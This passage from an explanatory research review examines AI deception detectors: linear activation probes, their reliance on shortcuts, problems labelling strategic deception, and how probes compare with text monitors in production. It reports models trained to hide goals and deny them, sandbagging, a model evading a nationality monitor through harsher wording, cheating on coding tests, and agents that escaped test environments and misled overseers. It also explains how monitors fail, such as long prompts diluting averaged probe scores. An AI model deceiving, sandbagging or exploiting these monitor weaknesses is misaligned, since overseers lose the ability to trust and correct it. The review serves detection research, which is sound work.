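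A probe with weights (1, 0) ignores the shortcut. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 1 on every row, so its AUROC is Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76 throughout. The first probe had access to the same information, but training didn't produce these weights because the first probe's weights gave a higher AUROC, 0.99 rather than 0.76.

More examples would help only if they weakened the shortcut's correlation with deception. If the shortcut were 3 points higher for deceptive replies in half of the training data and 3 points lower in the other half, its average difference would be zero and the best weights would be (1, 0).

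### Yoo and Skapars: the same activations, a better probe

Yoo and Skapars looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe, trained on role-play lies, did much worse on sandbagging and on an insider trader's report to a manager than on the trader's answer to a direct question. After they removed ambiguous replies, the training set had only 172 deceptive replies and 59 honest ones.

To find out whether the activations still separated honest from deceptive replies, they described each reply by its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the role-play activations vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If v_k is the k-th direction and ā is the average activation, a reply with activation a has the coordinate

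z_k = v_k · (a − ā)

Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 components and trained new probes on each test set, using five-fold cross-validation. These probes did well on all three sets, so the 100 components contained enough information to separate the classes. The table compares their AUROCs with those of probes trained on role-play.

| Training data and features | Report to manager | Direct question | Sandbagging |
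|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| The test set itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The third row comes from a greedy search. It starts with no components and, at each step, adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. It stops when no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. The probe's weights come from role-play, and the new dataset only determines which components the probe uses. On average, the search selected 15 components for the report, 8 for the direct question and 14 for sandbagging. Because the search uses labels from the new dataset, its scores are an upper bound on what choosing components could achieve.

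Simpler ways of choosing components did worse. The components that varied most matched the greedy choice only on the direct question. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations, as expected if the probe relied mainly on shortcuts. Yoo and Skapars also tried the components that best separated the classes in the new dataset, again with weights learned from role-play. This probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. That can happen when a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, like the shortcut in the last row of the worked example.

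The method in the second row used no labels from the new datasets. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest coordinates and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave low ratings to contrasts that seemed to depend on wording or subject. Yoo and Skapars ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got the highest rating both times. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search on the report, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the direct question, where transfer was already good, the choice of method made little difference.

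Many of the descriptions contrasted denying something with admitting it. A probe built on such components would help detect a trader who hides a tip, but might also flag one who truthfully denies having received one. According to GPT-5-mini, some of these components depended partly on words such as "yes" and "no".

These results come from one model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars also didn't test whether changing the chosen components would change the model's behavior, so the descriptions show what kinds of text the components respond to but not what role they play in a lie.

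### Training data that break the shortcut

Truth probes had this problem before deception probes did. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on subjects such as animals, cities and companies were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of training. On negated versions of these statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, below chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

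Levinstein and Herrmann listed properties that could be mistaken for truth in such data, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argued that researchers can't rule out all of them, because training requires statements that people can label with confidence, which tend to be uncontroversial.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) offered an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. In several models, one direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. A second direction also separates them, but its sign flips for negated statements. A probe trained only on statements without negation can use both directions, and the second then pushes the probe's score the wrong way on negated ones, as in the last row of the worked example. A method that estimates the two directions separately detected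 95% of lies in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. One of the researchers conceded in a discussion of the paper that the first direction might still be a combination of other features.

von Klinski and colleagues searched for shortcuts more systematically. They built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that usually accompanies truth:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, so the model considers the false answer more likely.
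- In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer but has no instruction to state it.
- In the compliance test, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model "answers" either (13) or [11].

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for a new probe and four of the eight earlier ones. The first column shows results for the harder version of the test described earlier, in which the true and false answers given by the flat-earther and 14 similar characters share a system prompt.

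| Training data | Characters, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructed pairs | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play lies | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of statement plus forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

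On the compliance test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance. The eighth scored 0.956 on that test but ranked every pair backwards on the persona test. The probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth, which works in most training data because models usually tell the truth and follow instructions at the same time.

The new probe is also linear. It differs from the probe in the row above mainly in its training data, a third of which consists of yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that orders the model to answer incorrectly. The researchers inserted both answers to each question and labelled them by whether they were correct. In these examples the false answer is both obedient and likely, so the probe can't use either property as a stand-in for truth. Its perfect score on tests built around those properties is therefore unsurprising. The result on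 the characters is more informative, because none of them appeared in training. It shows that an ordinary linear probe could find the signal in the same model's activations once obedience and likelihood were no longer reliable stand-ins for truth in the training data.

On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on the characters with a shared prompt, so it must have relied on a shortcut other than the three removed. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on the characters for all three models tested. But von Klinski and colleagues trained and tested it on short factual answers, so it might not detect deception by omission.

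#### Does it matter who wrote the training text?

Many training sets, including instructed pairs, are off-policy, meaning that the probed model didn't write the replies. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) examines this issue. Inserted text may be unusual for the model, and a probe may learn cues that are absent when the model writes its own replies.

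Experiments by von Klinski and colleagues show that a probe trained off-policy can still transfer. They trained their new probe only on inserted answers, yet its AUROC was 0.980 on answers the model had written while playing the characters or an ordinary assistant. The "did you lie?" probe, trained on the model's own replies, scored 0.901 on the same test. The two probes differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the training text.

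Transfer may also depend on why the model lies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write all the replies itself, but gave it either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on uninstructed ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on uninstructed lies. Most of the signal was therefore common to both settings, and probes detected it more reliably when trained on the subtler, uninstructed lies.

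Luikham also trained probes to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16.4% of uninstructed fabrications and 39.3% of uninstructed omissions. Probes trained on uninstructed lies correctly labelled 92.5% and 77.1%. Again, the activations held information that the probes trained on instructed lies missed.

### Is there one deception feature?

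A probe trained on the new dataset can succeed by learning that dataset's own shortcuts. In the last row of the worked example, the class averages differ by 1 on the real feature and by −1 on the shortcut, so the best weights are (1, −1). These give s = √2 and an AUROC of Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, which is higher than the 0.76 from the real feature alone. On the original training data, the same probe would separate the averages by 1 − 3 = −2 and have an AUROC of only 0.16, because the shortcut's correlation with deception is reversed there.

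In Yoo and Skapars' sandbagging experiments, the probe might have learned to recognize the task rather than deception, because the model has to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others. Its score of 0.869 shows that the activations separate these particular honest and deceptive replies, but not that they do so by representing deception.

The greedy search is a stricter test because the weights also have to work on role-play, but it can still succeed by coincidence. Even if role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of the 100 components would point the same way in both by chance, and a search guided by labels can pick those out. Testing on held-out sandbagging examples doesn't prevent this, because the coincidence holds throughout the dataset. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on the full datasets, it chose no component for all three. The two insider-trading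 sets shared none, even though both involve hiding the same kind of trade. One component chosen for both the report and sandbagging mainly contrasted language about medical leave with language about projects.

The components chosen by description are better evidence of something shared, because no labels from the new datasets influenced that choice. But using these components improved transfer much more on the report than on sandbagging.

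#### Training on everything at once

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that directions for truth range from general to specific and exist side by side. The paper uses Llama 3.3 70B and ten datasets, which include five kinds of true and false statements, sycophantic answers, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes trained on one kind of statement worked on the other four but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on an "expectation-inverted" set, where the user asks for false statements, so a true one counts as a lie. But a single probe trained on all ten datasets did well on all of them.

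Failed transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't prove that no direction works for both. However, the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of deception it was tested on, so its success isn't evidence that it would catch a new kind. The direction it found may also be a sum of separate features. Suppose one feature differs by 3 standard deviations between the classes in the first dataset and not at all in the second, while another does the reverse. A probe with weights (1, 1) has an AUROC of Φ(3/2) ≈ 0.93 on both. On a third dataset, where neither feature differs, its AUROC is 0.5. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and they recommend training on data as varied as possible without assuming this will cover everything.

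#### Counting directions

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tried to count the directions that predict deception. They had Qwen models of different sizes, some further trained for reasoning, write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. They then removed the probe's direction w from every activation x,

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w,

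trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two larger ones. With so many usable directions, two probes can both be accurate on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere.

But the number of rounds can exceed the number of separate deception features, because a probe's direction usually differs from the line between the class averages. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method that blocks every linear classifier in one step, and for a yes-or-no label it needs to remove only one dimension. Suppose the shortcut in the worked example had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The best weights would then be proportional to (3, 1), and removing that direction would leave the direction (1, −3), along which the averages still differ by 8. A second probe could use this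 difference to reach an AUROC of about 0.73, although the classes differ along only one line. Boxo and colleagues also used only one kind of deception, so their experiment can't show which of the directions would transfer.

#### Directions that detect and directions that control

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them and seeing what changes. Ying and colleagues did this on Llama 3.1 8B with factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Factual questions may have favored directions learned from facts, so the model could still use the general direction when it lies.

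Luikham found that probes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to reply, could barely tell which uninstructed replies would be deceptive (AUROC 0.604). Yet directions computed at that token were the most effective for changing behavior. Subtracting the direction derived from instructed fabrications turned 97% of the model's uninstructed fabrications into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions, though the number of scenarios was small. A direction can therefore influence lying without detecting it well. A probe that does detect lying well may rely on a by-product that another model, or the same model after more training, doesn't produce when it lies.

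## Can deception be labelled well enough to test a detector?

Researchers can label some lies well enough to test a detector, but they can't yet do this for strategic deception, the kind that worries them most. They can know where a fake image came from, but they have to infer a model's intent from what it writes and does, so they can reasonably disagree about whether a transcript contains deception.

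Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider this the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome.

### Reflex or strategy?

Biologists have the same problem with animals. A stick insect's shape misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A bluffing poker player acts on a belief about how the opponent will react, and would play differently against someone else. Smith and colleagues adapt this scale from a 1986 book on animal deception and count only behavior like the bluff as strategic.

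Learned behavior is hard to place on the scale. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may want its owner to think it does, or may have learned that whining leads to playtime in the garden. One way to find out is to change the situation. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit.

Researchers fine-tuned a language model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it has probably just learned a response to a name. A harder case to label is a model that summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have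 been deliberately concealing information, or it may have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but would want experiments before deciding.

Reflexes and plans may have little in common inside the model, so a detector that recognized every deliberate scheme could still miss the Alice model. A benchmark that labels both as deception would count that miss as an error.

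### Is playing a liar deception?

Many deception tests ask the model to play a role. In one example from the MASK dataset of Ren and colleagues, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were. MASK labels this a lie because it contradicts the prompt. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story would, so the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

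Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most MASK prompts implausible, and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher would. The question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts are, so these answers don't show what the model assumed while it was playing the agent. The insider-trading test, on which deception probes have done well, has the same ambiguity because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

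Some apparent lies may be attempts to follow awkward instructions. In an early version of the harm-pressure test, a user said the correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that the choice was deliberate, which makes it unlikely that the answer was meant to deceive the user.

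von Klinski and colleagues settle the role-play question by definition. They call a reply a lie if it contradicts what the model believes as its default assistant, whatever character it is playing. To establish that belief, they ask the ordinary assistant each question five times and discard questions on which it doesn't give the true answer. Their reason is practical: a false claim can harm a user whether or not the model was acting. This makes the labels clear, but a detector that met the standard would also have to flag false statements by a character in a story that the user had requested.

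### Does a prompt cause a lie or change a belief?

Many test sets rely on establishing what a model believes in one conversation and assuming that it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and gave up the claim only after extensive questioning with convincing evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, a request to stop role-playing was enough to make Gemini drop the claim, as it almost always was for MASK characters. The first prompt may therefore have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

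Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure can also mislabel confusion as lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) labelled lies this way, then used GPT-5 to review the labels. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in a test of whether models favor text presented as their own. In the tests of agreement with users, many answers had probably changed at random, but the original labels counted every change toward the user's opinion as a lie. GPT-5 is also an imperfect judge. It agreed with a human on 80% of the factual lies and 70% of the misleading explanations, with only ten examples of each.

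Random labelling errors limit how well any detector can score. Suppose a share a of the examples labelled as lies are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really lies. If the mislabelled examples are otherwise typical, a perfect detector will have an AUROC of only

1 − (a + b)/2

Labelling errors can limit a detector's score. If 30% of the lies and 10% of the honest examples were mislabelled, a perfect detector would score 0.80. The errors that Cooney and colleagues reported in the harm-pressure setting could have this effect. Systematic errors can instead make a detector look better than it is. If a test labels all role-play as lying, a detector of role-play will get a high score.

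### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model knows to be false. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But a model can also produce a false statement by reflex, in a story, or after a prompt has changed its beliefs, so the same problems remain in a milder form.

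Researchers can also take labels from the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. But the method labels deception as honest if the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. A detector could then do well by recognizing written plans to deceive, and the test wouldn't show whether it can catch a model that leaves its plans unwritten. The method also favors detectors that read the reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning did best on the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues, partly because the researchers had discarded training examples in which the reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief.

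Researchers can try to produce labelled lies by training a model organism to hold a belief and deny it. The labels are correct only if the model holds that belief, and fine-tuning may change what a model writes without changing what it believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the sentence as an automatic response. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

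Indirect questions can provide better evidence. Cooney and colleagues tested models that had been trained to believe the user is a woman. One question asked for a French translation of a sentence about visiting a bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. On a set of such questions, an earlier model with this kind of training still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. In 60% of cases, one version of Cooney and colleagues' own models acted on the gender it had been trained to assume, and a newer version did so in 78%. Even a model that fully held the belief might not reach 100%, because some questions have good answers that don't depend on gender.

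Deception "in the wild" offers stronger evidence of what an agent believes when its actions contradict what it says. But real incidents can be explained in many ways, and Smith and colleagues doubted in 2025 that models deceived strategically in such settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since pointed to incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. These incidents are better candidates for deception than role-play is, though researchers still have to establish why each agent acted as it did.

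Finally, detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can check without labelled examples of strategic deception, and that a developer is unlikely to halt a deployment because of an alarm from an untested detector.

### Labelling only what the model believes to be false

Hollinsworth and colleagues turn the first workaround into a precise rule. They label a reply a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context. Any one of three criteria can establish the belief:

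1. **Context.** The conversation contains clear evidence, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model then says that the test passed.
2. **Neutral questioning.** The model gives one answer without pressure and the opposite answer when the prompt contains an incentive to do so. In one experiment, the researchers kept exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that favored a different answer.
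3. **Known training.** The model did well on training data that it could have mastered only by absorbing the belief. This covers well-known facts as well as goals that researchers have trained into a model.

The main advantage of the context criterion is that other people can check its labels using only the transcript. The same labelled example therefore works for any competent model. This let the researchers build a training set of 163,016 transcripts, with an estimated labelling error of 0.74%.

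The rule ignores intent, and it doesn't cover misleading truths. An agent that reports nine successful tests but omits a tenth that failed has said nothing false. A follow-up question such as "Did every test pass?" can lead the agent to state a falsehood, but only if someone thinks to ask it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that they avoid many, but not all, of the problems that Smith and colleagues describe. Their criteria don't settle whether Gemini is lying in the Qwen experiment, because someone still has to decide whether the line in the system prompt counts as evidence or as pressure. Gemini is honest when it claims to be Qwen if the line is evidence, but it is lying if the line is pressure, because it identifies itself correctly without the line.

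### A denied goal, judged both ways

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers who ask about graphics processors toward Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny having this goal. They trained it to behave normally with users on the free tier. One line of the system prompt specifies which kind of user the model is serving.

By the known-training criterion, the denial to a business customer is a lie. The model recommended Bird Labs in response to 158 of 159 test questions from business customers and none from free users. It also wrote the goal in its reasoning in nearly every business conversation, and revealed it in 99 of 100 conversations where it was given a secret password.

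Training included examples of the recommendations, the denials and the response to the password, so the model could have learned three habits without any plan connecting them. To call the denial strategic in Smith and colleagues' sense, researchers would also need to show that it depends on what the model expects the listener to believe. They could test, for instance, whether the model still denies the goal to someone who has already seen proof.

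The two views therefore give different labels to the same sentence, and the label can also change with the user. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* defines a lie detector as a method that judges whether a statement is a lie for the model in question, but here knowing the model isn't enough to label the statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, and their probe flagged only 2% of its denials. That may be the right result under their definition, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would not learn about the goal.

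Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a model that gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and denies underperforming. The evidence that it hides a belief looks strong. Cooney and colleagues, who built the model, found that it and a sister model reasoned about underperforming on an average of 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials whose written reasoning revealed the goal. Yet their probe separated these denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63.

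They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. This case was also the hardest of the eight they tested for a separate language model trained to interpret activations. When the model had answered a maths question earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. But that answer also puts evidence of the behavior in the transcript, so the probe may have responded to the evidence rather than to a revived belief. If researchers can question a label because the detector scored badly on it, the test can no longer show that the detector fails, so they need to settle the labels before they see the scores.

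### How far a high score reaches

A detector that scores well on instructed lies may not catch even the other kinds of lies that researchers can elicit. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect lies and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. They suspect that doubtful labels contributed to the gap, since a detector may have learned to recognize a change of role instead of a lie.

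Before extending a result from another kind of deception to spontaneous strategic deception, researchers need a reason to think that both produce the same signal inside the model. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have different mechanisms from strategic deception. Strategic deception itself might not have a single mechanism. By analogy, a chess program can use the same tactic repeatedly without any internal feature that represents it, because each move comes from a fresh search.

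The available test cases also tend to be easy. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test sets only from lies that some method already exposes. A capable model might also recognize a test and lie less skilfully than it would in real use.

Games could provide evidence of whether a lie detector works without a label for every statement. Smith and colleagues propose giving the detector to one of two equally skilled players in a game that rewards bluffing. If that player wins more than half the time, the detector is useful. But the detector could have learned something specific to the game, such as which role a player has, so it would need testing on other games too.

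How much the difficulty of labelling deception matters depends on what a developer wants to show. A developer can test a sabotage detector on labelled actions without knowing what the agent believed. Concluding that a model has no hidden goal does require reliable labels for belief, and Cooney and colleagues consider that kind of assurance far beyond current methods.

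## Do activation probes beat models that read the text, and how do they fare in production?

Neither probes nor text monitors consistently perform better. Probes do better when the visible text is misleading or the monitor lacks the information to check it. Text monitors do better on lies that contradict facts most models have learned, and they also catch more of some unfamiliar attacks. But probes need far less compute, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built systems in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model examines a small part of it.

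Activation probes and text monitors both rely on a foundation model. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of direct comparisons as mixed, and those results depend heavily on what text the monitor is given.

### When the text is misleading

A reasoning model may write in its chain of thought that a harmful request is illegal and then help anyway. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether monitors could use the chain of thought to predict whether the answer would be safe. They used open models fine-tuned on maths and science problems. This fine-tuning tends to make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

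The probe was a logistic regression on last-layer activations from the end of the reasoning, reduced to 50 principal components. The table compares it with several text-based methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores are F1 out of 100, which here combines the share of "safe" predictions that are right with the share of safe answers the monitor identifies.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
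|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, a small text model fine-tuned for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| The benchmark's own harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also beat the full GPT-4.1, a larger model than GPT-4.1 nano, in a test with 60 examples after both were given the same 100 labelled examples to learn from. It beat seven graduate students too. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up shortcuts such as the length of the reasoning.

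The probe's lead is less consistent on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 54.2, while a harmfulness classifier that read the reasoning one paragraph at a time scored 61.1. Some of the probe's advantage in F1 may therefore come from a better threshold.

Chan and colleagues also trained and tested the probe on the same model and benchmark, so these results don't show that it would recognize a new kind of misbehavior. After training on complete reasoning, however, the probe could predict the final answer from unfinished reasoning. Its F1 rose from about 50 before the model had reasoned at all to between 75 and 80 at the end. A developer could use such a probe to stop some harmful answers before the model writes them.

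Text monitors can also fail because they can't detect whether an answer is correct. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are useless because of subtle errors. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study, but linear probes detected them reliably.

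According to Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, the researchers trained their probes on instructed pairs, so the deception in the fake harmful answers was new to them. It also reports that, on three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of replies to ordinary requests. The ordinary replies are an easy comparison, because they differ from the fake answers in subject as well as in honesty.

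A harder test used harmful-themed maths problems whose answers the researchers could check. The probes had an average F1 of 49.2, compared with 47.0 for GPT-5 and 43.5 for GPT-4.1 nano. In this test, the text monitors could read the model's reasoning, which often stated the plan to deceive. The probes had a much larger advantage over monitors that saw only the final answer.

### When a text judge can check the facts

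In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* (2026) describes an entry that led both tracks for most of the month.

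The table shows AUROC on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Organizers' text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organizers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, text and internal signals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

In EleutherAI's text method, the judge answered the user's question before seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims. The judge then decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It did this twice, with the two options in opposite orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first or second.

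Internal signals raised the average by only 0.019, and a probe may have contributed little of that gain. On every example, EleutherAI used the suspect model's probability of admitting that its reply was inaccurate or dishonest, which is much like the self-report baseline described earlier. A linear probe affected the score only if the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

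EleutherAI limited the probe's role because its probes had transferred badly. It later tested five of them on a varied collection of deception datasets, and each one ranked lies as less deceptive than honest replies on at least one dataset. SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring about 0.95 with text and 0.97 with internal signals, again a gap of about 0.02. All these scores are probably too high, since teams could keep adjusting their detectors to the same validation sets.

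The contest also favored text judges, because many of the lies contradicted facts the judge knew. EleutherAI showed how large this advantage can be by giving judges 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B appeared to give exactly the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, Gemma had answered the question correctly five times out of five, so the reply was false. In the other half, Gemma had been wrong every time.

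Three judges from different model families separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the judge could itself answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate what another model knows. Ashuach and colleagues found the same overlap when they used one model's activations to predict which questions another model would answer correctly.

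Shared knowledge doesn't help a judge when a model lies about itself. In EleutherAI's control test, judges did no better than chance on denials that no outside fact could confirm or refute. A probe is more useful in such cases, as in the earlier experiment where it distinguished true from false denials of a hidden goal even though the wording was identical.

Text judges also compare well with detectors trained to catch lies. Hopkins and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that a larger model, prompted without any training examples, often detected lies better than the language models they had fine-tuned for the task.

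### Adding activations to a monitor that already reads the text

Developers can use both methods together, so it also matters how much a probe adds to a text monitor. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) compared a monitor that read only the text with one that also received a deception probe's score for each token. The monitor with the probe scores did only slightly better.

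Internal tools have been less useful for auditing, where an investigator has to work out what is wrong with a model instead of scoring a single reply. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers gave the agent different tools and ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

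With ordinary chat alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts for the target and collected the responses, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the target's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

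Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this study as evidence that internal tools failed to help an auditing agent. That overstates the result, because the tools did help on one group of models. None of the five internal tools was a deception probe, so the study provides little evidence about probes.

An agent can fail to use a good signal. One model secretly cheated on coding tests, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can interpret, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. But the agent investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with text-based tools, so better internal signals alone won't solve it.

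### A short signal in a long prompt

Probes in production have to handle inputs of very different lengths. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and tested them on requests for cyberattacks surrounded by a lot of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 13.7% of short attack requests and 99.1% of long ones.

Averaging fails because the harmless tokens drown out the harmful ones. Suppose that ordinary tokens have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that one harmful token scores 50. Among 100 tokens, it raises the prompt's average by

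50 / 100 = 0.5

If the ordinary scores vary independently, the averages of harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The harmful prompt therefore stands out by five standard deviations, and the AUROC is almost 1. Among 100,000 tokens, the same harmful token raises the average by only

50 / 100,000 = 0.0005

The standard deviation is now 1/√100,000 ≈ 0.003, about six times the signal. The AUROC falls to about 0.54, by the formula given earlier. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the average no longer reliably ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

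Learned attention reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the harmful token's attention score is 5 points higher than that of every other token. Its weight among 100 tokens is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99) ≈ 0.60

but among 100,000 tokens it is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99,999) ≈ 0.0015

The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of long attacks.

#### Using the maximum instead

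The largest token score stays at 50 however many ordinary tokens surround it. Kramár and colleagues used this in a design called MultiMax. It first passes each token's activation through a small neural network, which produces a vector y_j for token j. It then scores the vectors in several ways, each with its own learned direction v_h, and adds up the highest scores:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

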